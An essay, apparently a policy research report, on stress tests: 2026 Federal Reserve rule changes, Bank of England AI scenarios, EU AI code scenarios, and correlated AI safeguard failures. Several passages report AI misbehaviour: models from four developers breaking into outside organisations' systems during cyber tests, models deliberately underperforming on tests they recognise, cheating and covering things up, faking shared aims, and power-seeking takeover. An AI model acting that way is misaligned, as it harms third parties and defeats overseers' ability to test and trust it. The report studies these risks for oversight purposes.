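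A shortage of capital at one of the largest American banks could do great damage, so the theory gives Barr some support. It isn't decisive, because it concerns how banks invest and has little bearing on whether outsiders would find errors in a published model or on what the law requires. It does suggest that supervisors should consider disclosing only part of the test, for instance by publishing the equations but keeping some scenarios secret until after the date on which they measure banks' positions.

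### Separating the test from the requirement

Barr proposes setting capital buffers by ordinary regulation instead of by the test, at a level that keeps total capital the same. He argues that the legal case for publishing the models in advance would then disappear, because the test would no longer determine a legal requirement.

He thinks the current minimum buffer of 2.5% would suit most tested banks other than the very largest. Banks with big trading businesses have usually needed more, so he would add a requirement linked to the risks in their trading books. The Federal Reserve would still publish each bank's results, and could run several scenarios a year.

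This would remove much of the reason for gaming, since a bank could no longer lower its buffer by buying a cheap hedge. It would also make the buffers cruder. Barr concedes that two banks with the same trading risks but very different loans might face the same requirement. In exceptional cases, he would let the Federal Reserve use the test and its own judgement to set a higher requirement for an individual bank. That bank would presumably ask to see the reasoning, and the dispute about secret models could start again on a smaller scale.

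The banks disliked the idea. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that it was poor policy, inconsistent with the law, and contrary to commitments the Federal Reserve had made to the public and to a federal court.

### The rules of September 2026

The Federal Reserve chose disclosure. On 18 September 2026, Bowman said the coming reforms would "finally close the book on an opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*). She also wanted examiners and banks to discuss what they learned from their separate stress tests. The board adopted two rules on 30 September, with Barr voting against.

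Under the first rule, the Federal Reserve will ask for public comments every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models. The rule also sets the models for the 2027 test.

The same rule adds the second global market shock for banks with large trading books. Because the worse shock counts, a bank that relies on cheap hedges would have to buy protection against both. But the bank will be able to read both shocks in draft, so it will know which two combinations to insure against and can ignore the rest.

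Cook had pointed out a related problem with the timing in 2026. The Federal Reserve published its draft scenarios in October 2025, before the date when it would measure what each bank owned. She said this gave banks "a window to change their answers to score better", for instance by temporarily swapping securities. Her worry mattered less that year because the Federal Reserve had decided not to use the results to change any buffers.

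Its proposal would have closed this window by moving the measuring date from 31 December to 30 September (Federal Reserve, 2025). The final rule also adjusts the timetable, and the TNOnline report describes both rules as largely similar to the proposals. An earlier date stops a bank from rearranging its portfolio after reading the scenario, but the bank can still study the published models all year and buy assets whose losses the models underestimate.

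The second rule averages each bank's results over two years. Suppose a bank's capital ratio normally falls by 2 points in the test, but one year it falls by 4. Planned dividends add 0.6 points.

| Year | Fall in the test | Buffer based on one test | Buffer based on two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4.0 points | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.0 points | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 2.6% | 2.6% |

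Averaging halves the largest year-to-year change, from two points to one. That is sensible if the bad result in year 2 came from an odd scenario or an unusual day in the markets. But if the bank had become riskier, and its ratio fell by 4 points again in year 3, it would have spent a year with only half the extra capital it needed.

Barr doubts the Federal Reserve's prediction that the rules will leave total required capital much the same. He calculated in October 2025 that the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. Under the new operational-risk model, for example, a deeper recession would no longer increase projected losses from fraud and lawsuits.

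The proposal offset most of this with lower revenue projections. Barr thinks the offset may not last, because the new revenue model relies on the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, and banks will have a reason to make those estimates optimistic. His $115 billion excludes the offset, so it would become an actual reduction only to the extent that the revenue projections rose.

The reforms have already delayed one update, through the freeze on buffers until 2027. Bowman said waiting would let the Federal Reserve correct any deficiencies in them. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) saw the freeze as proof that the comment process was making the test stagnate, because the freeze left banks with requirements based on outdated risks.

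Averaging will begin in 2028, so that both of the tests it combines will have used models open to public comment. Pressure to limit the Federal Reserve's discretion further is unlikely to stop before then. Six trade associations welcomed the new openness when they commented on the first draft scenarios in December 2025, but the Financial Services Forum's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency, but Leave Key Questions* (2025) shows that they still saw important unanswered questions about the Federal Reserve's discretion. If Barr is right about one-sided comments, the final scenarios for 2027 and later years should usually be milder than the drafts.

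## How are stress scenarios being applied to AI?

Financial supervisors now write scenarios in which AI causes the stress. AI developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to write scenarios for the risks of their own models. Some have also proposed that regulators test AI developers much as they test banks. Work on the financial system is the furthest advanced, particularly in the UK.

### The Bank of England's plans

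In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests and scenarios were valuable tools for understanding AI.

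She did not promise a separate AI test. Instead, the Bank would work out a range of plausible economic outcomes from AI and use it to make sure that its broader stress testing covered them. It would also add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and study by simulation how AI agents might behave if they traded in financial markets. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps with little human supervision.)

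### A crash in AI shares, or a boom that costs jobs

The Bank of England published one economic scenario in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, in which investors lower their expectations of how productive and profitable AI will be. US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher company borrowing costs account for about half of that fall, and lower share prices for about 36%.

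The Bank concluded that its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which UK banks withstood, already covered economic damage on this scale. The fall in share prices is also smaller than the 50% in the latest EU test and the 58% in the latest American one. For ordinary loan losses, a separate AI test would add little, because a borrower who loses her job in a recession misses the same mortgage payments whether AI or a war caused it.

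AI stress scenarios could include more detail on which losses would occur together. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022, and the S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares. Five large technology companies buy much of what the rest of the AI industry sells, and some companies invest in their own customers. Bad news for one company could therefore lower expected earnings at many others.

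Disappointment about AI could push down the prices of government bonds as well as shares, because investors expect AI to raise economic growth, which would make public debt easier to sustain. In the Bank's July scenario, the markets for US and UK government bonds kept working well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had not, but the published scenario does not explore that case.

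Real events have tested these links only mildly. AI shares fell in July 2026, and investors who had borrowed to buy them made the fall worse by selling. The Bank of England found no spillover to core markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. The Bank was more worried in the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), where it judged that AI investment, paid for in increasingly complex and circular ways, was making stress in one market more likely to spread to another.

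Banks could also lose money if AI succeeds quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that in March the Bank of England was planning to examine a shock in which AI destroys large numbers of jobs and businesses. The Bank was also considering whether to include the resulting loan defaults in its bank stress tests. The July report left the effect on jobs for later work.

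A scenario in which companies replace workers with AI would be hard to build from past recessions, in which unemployment rises as output falls. With AI, unemployment could rise while output grew. The Federal Reserve's method of choosing a GDP path to fit unemployment would not produce that combination.

No single AI scenario can cover both the danger that AI disappoints and the danger that it advances very quickly. Suppose a lender has £100 million of loans to data-centre builders and £100 million to software companies. If AI disappoints, it might lose £8 million on the data-centre loans and £1 million on the software loans. If AI advances fast enough to take over much of what the software companies sell, it might lose nothing on the data-centre loans and £9 million on the software loans. A test based only on disappointment would make the software loans look safe and encourage banks to make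 more of them.

### Cyberattacks and shared suppliers

Capital can cover losses but can't restart a payment system, so when the Bank of England tests firms against cyberattacks and technical failures, it looks at how disruption would spread and how firms would restore their services. The current round of its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST), launched in April 2026, examines the failure of a cloud computing provider and other suppliers. Firms take part voluntarily, and the Bank will publish general findings in summer 2027.

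The Bank of England's 2027 round of stress tests will include a scenario on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

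The July report gives an idea of what such a scenario might contain. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered three ways in which AI's ability to find and exploit flaws in software could develop:

- **Defenders stay ahead.** Firms fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them. They are under constant strain, and come to depend on a few AI companies for their defence.
- **Shared suppliers fail.** Large firms defend themselves well, but an attack on a smaller supplier, or on the energy or telecoms networks they all use, disrupts many of them together.
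- **Attackers get ahead.** AI improves quickly, criminals or hostile states gain access to it, and known but unfixed flaws pile up. Attackers can then exploit the same flaw at several firms and suppliers.

In all three, firms have to fix software much more often, and a rushed fix can itself cause an outage. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

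Suppose a bank normally fixes up to 50 software flaws a month, and one fix in 100 causes an outage. If it learns of 40 flaws a month, it keeps up and has an outage every two or three months. If AI raises that to 200, the bank can either keep its old pace and add 150 unfixed flaws a month to its backlog, or fix all 200 and have about two outages a month. If its suppliers and competitors face the same choice in the same month, their outages will tend to happen at the same time, even if nobody attacks them.

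The Bank attached no probabilities or losses to these scenarios, so it could not use them to set a requirement for any firm. They are more useful for deciding what to test. In the middle scenario, each bank could have good defences and still stop working when the shared supplier did, so testing banks one by one is not enough. The Bank is also asking whether firms need stronger ways to recover, such as the ability to rebuild a system from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in service that provides the bare minimum. These measures share one of capital's main advantages because they help regardless of what caused the failure.

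### Trading agents that behave alike

AI agents could also create second-round effects in financial markets. If many firms used similar agents to trade, the agents might all sell when prices fell and push them down further. Past prices are of little use for assessing this danger because few such agents have traded so far. In July 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said that trading by AI agents was "still more talk than actuality" (Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

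Firms do use agents for other work. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered the Bank and FCA's latest survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey describes only the firms that took part, but it suggests that many firms already use agents while keeping people in charge of decisions.

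The Bank is working with authorities abroad on simulations to find out when AI agents would trade alike, and perhaps how to design them not to. These simulations have an advantage over the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, in which people had to predict what they would do in a crisis. Researchers can put an AI model through the same crash a thousand times and record what it does. But a trading firm would give its agent its own data, instructions and limits, which the researchers may not know. The simulations could therefore overstate how similarly agents would trade in a real market, or understate it if the agents all hit similar loss limits on the same day.

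The Bank may extend this work to the whole financial system by choosing AI as the subject of its next system-wide exercise, but it had not decided by October, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise on private markets already includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI's development. Also in October, the government asked the Financial Policy Committee to consider the risks from frontier models and agents, according to The Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026).

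### Scenarios that AI developers write themselves

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) applies scenarios to the AI models themselves. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and their systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI.

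For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer commits to writing scenarios in which the harm could happen. The number of scenarios and their level of detail should be appropriate to the risk. The developer then uses them for risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which its model could lead to the harm. It also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or words.

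These duties resemble banks' own stress tests before 2008 more than the official tests that came later. Each developer writes its own scenarios and decides how severe they should be. Banks with the same freedom chose mild scenarios. However, a developer that signs the code also has to report its assessment to the EU's AI Office. The code requires scenarios for each risk separately, so a developer could comply without considering an event that caused several harms at once. For instance, thieves who stole a model and removed its safeguards could use it for both cyberattacks and weapons research. The code allows developers to include such a scenario, but most banks missed similar links before the crisis.

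*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a more structured method for catastrophes that have never happened. One group writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters in a separate group estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates into an overall picture of the risk. The table shows how this could work, using invented scenarios and figures.

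| Scenario | Chance per year | Damage | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on one payment company | 1 in 50 | £2 billion | £40 million |
| Failure of a shared cloud supplier | 1 in 200 | £20 billion | £100 million |
| Attack that halts several industries | 1 in 1,000 | £300 billion | £300 million |

The total is £440 million a year, and the least likely scenario accounts for more than two-thirds of it. If the underwriters put that scenario's probability at a third of its true value, the total would drop to £240 million. If the scenario writers never thought of it, the total would be £140 million. This is a good reason to put as much effort into imagining scenarios as into estimating their probabilities, though estimates for events that nobody has seen could easily be wrong by more than a factor of three.

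Dividing the work also means that people who have spent weeks on a story don't have to judge how likely it is. But an underwriter who only reads a long, vivid scenario could still fall for the conjunction fallacy and overestimate its chances. It might help to have underwriters estimate the chance of a broad type of event, such as any attack that halts several industries, before they read a particular story about one.

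The average damage from each scenario in the table can be added together even if the scenarios are linked, but the chance of two happening in the same year depends on how they are linked. If the underwriters estimate each scenario separately, someone still has to check whether one stolen model or one software flaw could cause two of them.

### Could regulators test AI developers as they test banks?

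Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, has written a paper for Microsoft on the lessons bank stress tests offer for AI, and Nathan Barnard has written a report on the same subject. How well the tests carry over to AI depends on whether each part of a bank test has an equivalent there.

| Part of a bank test | Nearest AI counterpart | Is there a real equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | A list of the developer's models, who can use them, what they can connect to, and their safeguards | Partly. There is no standard format, and the list changes with every release |
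| Scenario | Scenarios that developers write under the EU code | Partly. No regulator sets one scenario for all developers |
| Loss model | Tests of what a model can do | **None.** The tests don't convert a scenario into an amount of harm |
| Capital | Safeguards, insurance, the ability to shut a model down | **None.** Nothing absorbs every kind of harm |
| Minimum ratio | Limits on capability or risk that developers set for themselves | **None.** There is no common measure to set a minimum for |
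| Consequence of failing | Delaying, restricting or withdrawing a model | Partly. The developer usually decides |

There are so many tests of AI models that the lack of a loss model is easy to overlook. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that the latest models can complete simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model could. But as the Bank of England points out, nobody was defending those networks, so the results don't show that the models could reliably break into a well-defended company.

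Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of simulated attacks, and criminals use it to attack 1,000 real companies. If the simulation is realistic, the criminals break into 300 of them. If real defenders stop nine out of ten of the attacks that would have worked in the simulation, the criminals break into 30. To estimate the damage, a regulator would also need to know what each break-in costs and whether one could spread to other companies. Bank supervisors estimate such quantities from decades of loan records and still make large errors.

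AI's lack of an equivalent to bank capital matters even more. Capital absorbs losses even from events that the test left out, but a filter that stops a model from giving advice on biological weapons does nothing to stop a cyberattack. Requiring developers to hold capital would not generally solve this, because a developer could have enough to survive a disaster that killed thousands of people. An AI test would therefore depend much more on choosing the right scenarios than a bank test does. The nearest equivalent to capital may be measures that work against many kinds of harm, such as releasing a model gradually or being able to shut it down quickly.

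AI models also change faster than loan portfolios. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that frontier models last two or three months before more powerful ones replace them. The Bank's current cyber test will take more than a year from launch to published findings, and on Bailey's figures developers would replace their best models at least four times in that period. An annual test of developers would mostly describe models that were no longer the most capable.

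An AI model might also react to being tested. Bailey said, citing the companies that develop them, that AI models learn to cheat and cover things up. Bank managers have gamed stress tests too, but testing a loan doesn't change how it performs. A regulator would need to check that a model behaved the same way when nothing indicated a test.

Other features of bank tests, which don't require a capital ratio, could carry over more easily. Even without a loss model, a standard inventory of each developer's models, users and safeguards would help a regulator compare developers, much as the common data format of 2009 did for banks. A regulator could also give every developer the same scenario, check the answers itself, and keep part of the test secret until it had settled which models to examine.

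Publishing the results would be harder without something like the public money that backed American banks in 2009. If a regulator announced that a widely used AI model had failed, hospitals and banks that depended on it might have to stop using it at short notice. Many would probably switch to the same few alternatives, making them more dependent on a common supplier. The regulator would need a plan for these disruptions before publishing any results.

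UK supervisors will soon have some access to companies of this kind. The Treasury can designate a technology supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system, and the Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. By July, four suppliers had been nominated, and the Bank's supervisors will oversee them. The regime aims to keep services running for financial firms, so supervisors would not learn from it alone whether a model was dangerous to anyone else.

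### Buffers that grow with capability

Pranav Mehta proposed in 2026 that AI developers have safety buffers that tighten as their models become more capable. The untested proposal resembles the countercyclical capital buffer, which authorities raise in good times.

To illustrate such a rule with invented numbers, suppose a model can complete 10% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its safeguards let through one dangerous request in 100. About one attempt in 1,000 then succeeds. If a new version can complete 50% of the tasks, its safeguards must let through no more than one request in 500 to keep the risk the same. A buffer would lower that limit further, say to one in 1,000, because the tests may have missed some of what the model can do.

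A rule like this would help because the developer would know in advance that a more capable model needs better safeguards, and couldn't wait for an accident before improving them. The EU code already contains a looser version. Developers have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, which should allow for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment.

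The numbers are hard to choose. The Federal Reserve could base its 10% unemployment floor on several severe recessions, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters for calculating how large a buffer should be. The calculation in the example also assumes that safeguards fail equally often for everyone. If skilled attackers are better both at getting past the safeguards and at using the answers, more than one attempt in 1,000 will succeed, and the buffer will be smaller than calculated.

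## Do scenarios handle linked AI failures better than multiplied probabilities?

Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk come from multiplying a series of probabilities. If the failures are linked, the result can be far too small. Scenarios handle links better, but they don't give an overall probability, which some decisions need.

### Multiplying the premises of an argument

The standard example is an argument about AI systems that seek power in ways their developers never intended. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 (one that drastically reduces what humanity could achieve in the long run) into six premises. He gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

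| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
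| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The multiplication is valid however closely the premises are linked, as long as each probability takes the earlier premises as given. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

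Multiplying the probabilities of linked events misleads when people use the separate probabilities of B and C instead of the probability of each given the events before it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, counts this among the errors he calls *the multiple stage fallacy*. His example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implies a 1.6% chance of winning. Once Trump had got through four of the six stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky suggests, in a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), that Silver judged the later stages by his original beliefs about Trump, not the beliefs he would hold after seeing Trump win the early ones.

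Suppose there was an even chance that voters liked Trump far more than commentators thought. If they did, he had a 90% chance of passing each stage, and if they didn't, he had a 10% chance. His overall chance of passing any one stage is then 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But passing the first stage is evidence that voters like him, which raises his chance of passing the second to 82%. His chance of passing the third is then 89%, and about 90% for each later stage. Multiplying these gives a 27% chance of winning, 17 times Silver's figure.

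One nomination can't show how often forecasters make this mistake. Carlsmith tried to avoid it, saying, for example, that the fourth premise becomes much more likely if we assume the second and third. But he warns that people may struggle to imagine how they would update on earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Even a modest error of this kind matters, since the result would be 9.5% if the right figures for the fourth and fifth premises were 80% and 60%.

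Links can also lower probabilities. For example, an AI accident that cost $1 trillion might frighten governments into action, which would make the fifth premise less likely.

The possible error from ignoring links is larger when the probabilities are small. Even if Carlsmith's six figures had been separate probabilities, the chance of all six premises being true could not exceed 40%, the lowest of them, so the product would be at most about eight times too small. Safeguards are supposed to fail rarely, so multiplying their failure rates can produce much larger errors. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

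### Three safeguards and one bad state

A more realistic case lies between those extremes. Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time on average. There is a 5% chance that the developer's tests have overlooked a whole type of dangerous request. If they have, each safeguard fails 80% of the time. Otherwise, each must fail about 6.3% of the time to keep the average at 10%.

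| | Chance of this state | Each safeguard fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 95% | 6.3% | 0.025% |
| Bad state | 5% | 80% | 51% |
| Average over both | | 10% | 2.6% |
| If failures were independent | | 10% | 0.1% |

All three safeguards fail together 26 times as often as they would if they were independent, and about 99% of those joint failures happen in the bad state. A developer that tested only in ordinary conditions would find no link between the safeguards. It would multiply three failure rates of 6.3% and conclude that all three fail together about once in 4,000 times, when the true figure is about once in 39. Banks made a similar mistake when they fitted their models to calm years.

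With a scenario that assumes the bad state, the developer can calculate the 51% joint failure rate without knowing that the state has a 5% chance. The developer does need the 80% failure rate for each safeguard, but may be able to measure it by recreating the bad state. The 51% also assumes that the three failures are independent once the state is fixed. If they aren't, the joint failure rate in the bad state could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Knowing only that each safeguard fails 10% of the time on average leaves a proportionally much wider range, from zero to 10%.

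Deciding how much to spend on the problem does require an estimate of how likely the bad state is. Suppose a joint failure would cost £100 million. For £1 million a year, the developer could make one safeguard work as well in the bad state as in ordinary conditions, which would cut the joint failure rate there from 51% to 4%. This would save an average of £2.4 million a year if the bad state has a 5% chance each year, but only £0.24 million if the chance is 0.5%. The spending is worthwhile if the chance is above about 2%, so the developer needs only a rough idea of whether it is above or below that level.

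Linked failures can also make a less reliable safeguard the better choice. If the developer replaced one of the three safeguards with one that fails 20% of the time in either state, all three would fail together 0.7% of the time instead of 2.6%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prioritize techniques with unusual weaknesses over techniques that fail less often but share their weaknesses with others.

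Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. The three cheapest techniques to use were training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. These three shared almost all their weaknesses. All of them might fail, for instance, if a model learned early in its training to pretend to share its developers' aims. Two other techniques had weaknesses that overlapped less. One has AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and the other changes a model's internal representation of ideas such as honesty. They reached these judgements by argument, not measurement, and call their analysis exploratory.

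### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, which is a simpler question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. Each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

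Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer that replaces an old model with a better one from a competitor may therefore get fewer errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more with those of its other models.

Shared errors matter when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

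They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any employer would reject, so shared error explains only part of the gap. In such cases, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recommends looking at the chance that all the models fail the same person, as well as each model's error rate.

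A majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against it. If 15 models made independent errors and were each right 75% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

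Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how tempting the wrong answers are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so even forecasters working independently would have correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training, which would make the correlation harder to interpret.

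A hard question can still cause models to fail together, however much or little they have in common. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier measurement of seven stacked safeguards, in which joint failures were more frequent than the product of the separate failure rates. Most of that correlation disappeared among cases of similar difficulty. Difficulty played much the same role there as the bad state in the example, and a scenario holds that kind of common cause fixed.

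These results are good evidence that buying models from several companies does not make their errors independent. They are much weaker evidence about disasters, because a developer can't use a correlation measured on exam questions to work out how often its safeguards would fail together against a skilled attacker.

### One contractor and four developers

In 2026 four leading AI developers had a more ordinary linked failure. All four used Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained access to outside organisations' systems.

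After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents found in the review, each involving a different organisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Maundrill's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (2026) reported that one of Meta's models had exploited a security flaw at a third party during a test.

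Google was the last of the four developers to confirm a breach. In September it said that its Gemini model had inadvertently broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. It had earlier stressed that the models had not escaped from a secure environment, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

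Before the link was known, an outsider might have thought that four developers' precautions had failed separately. If each developer had a 5% chance of such a failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, all four would fail in the same year about once in 160,000 years. When all four rely on one contractor, the probability that they fail together is closer to the probability that the contractor makes a serious mistake.

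Constantin regards the episode as mainly a failure to manage a supplier, because a model that behaves aggressively in what it has been told is an exercise is doing what the exercise asked. That is a fair explanation of the attacks. It also suggests that the models' behavior was a second common cause, since an open internet connection does little harm unless a model uses it to attack someone. Models from four developers used it that way, so switching developers might not have prevented the problem.

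Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to a rate of about one in 47,000. This rate is a poor guide to the danger in a faulty test environment, because most of the runs presumably took place in environments that worked properly. A scenario could have started with the fault, without any estimate of how often contractors make mistakes. The developer would assume that a supposedly isolated test system was connected to the internet, then work out what the model could reach, how soon anyone would notice, and which other developers used the same system.

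Multiplied scores can hide the same danger. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes scoring an AI model's risk by multiplying its training compute, its autonomy, and its reach, meaning how many other systems and users it can affect. An isolated model has almost no reach, so its score is close to zero however capable it is. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for the most capable models, because their connections can change quickly. The Irregular incidents strongly support this minimum, since the models involved were supposed to be isolated.

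Mehta also argues that reviews of single models miss risks that build up across the industry. A method that gets past one developer's safeguards may also work on similar systems before their developers can respond. A scenario shared by all developers could include such a method.

### What a scenario can't supply

AI failures have no tested loss model and no equivalent of bank capital, which is a serious objection to copying bank stress tests. But multiplying probabilities doesn't provide either one, so the objection doesn't favor that method. Some useful questions can also be answered without a loss model. For example, a developer can disable two safeguards and check whether the remaining one stops a dangerous request.

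Insurers may be able to help estimate losses where AI causes familiar kinds of damage. For its 2024 data collection, the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a model for AI. An insurer can look up its customers in the affected area and add up the damage to their buildings, their lost business and the injuries to their workers. It could do something similar for the failure of a widely used AI model, if it knew which of its customers depended on the model. It has no such list of affected customers for a scenario in which people lose control of AI altogether.

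Both methods can miss causes that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't list the possible outcomes. They propose continually writing and pricing new scenarios so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined. Multiplying the probabilities of premises has the same problem, because it covers only the routes to catastrophe that someone has written down. Carlsmith accepts this and describes his estimate as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six of his premises being true.

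AI systems may also behave differently during tests. Mehta cites research in which advanced models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised. If a model recognises tests, all its results could be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and each test has an independent 50% chance of exposing a dangerous model. Passing ten tests lowers the chance that it is dangerous to about 0.005%. But if a dangerous model would recognise all ten tests and behave well in them, passing them leaves the chance at 5%.

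An ordinary scenario-based test has the same weakness. However, a developer can write a scenario in which its tests have failed to expose a dangerous model, then check which safeguards would still work, such as limits on what the model can connect to. This is harder to do with a list of test results, because every result depends on the assumption that the tests would expose a dangerous model.

Scenarios are more prone to the conjunction fallacy than multiplied probabilities are, because a detailed story can seem more likely than its parts allow. Carlsmith worries about this in his own argument, which he says feels like a very specific way for the future to go. Multiplying helps by showing how quickly the combined probability falls. In his table, it drops to 14% by the fourth premise, even though each of the first four has a probability of at least 40%. Someone reading the same events as a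 story might not notice how much has to go wrong.

### How useful is a total probability?

A set of scenarios doesn't produce an overall probability of disaster. How much this matters depends on how reliable that number would be. When Carlsmith multiplied low and high estimates for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

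The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable record or theory for an AI catastrophe. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a person is good at judging events that have never happened.

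Carlsmith agrees that his numbers are unstable and asks readers to treat them as tentative. He still prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk", because numbers make disagreements easier to discuss. If a critic accepts all his figures but gives the third premise a 10% chance instead of 40%, the result falls from 5.1% to 1.3%, and both sides know they should be arguing about how hard it is to build safe systems. Carlsmith adds that our actions are often bets about the future, even if nobody states a forecast. A government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as if the risk were very small.

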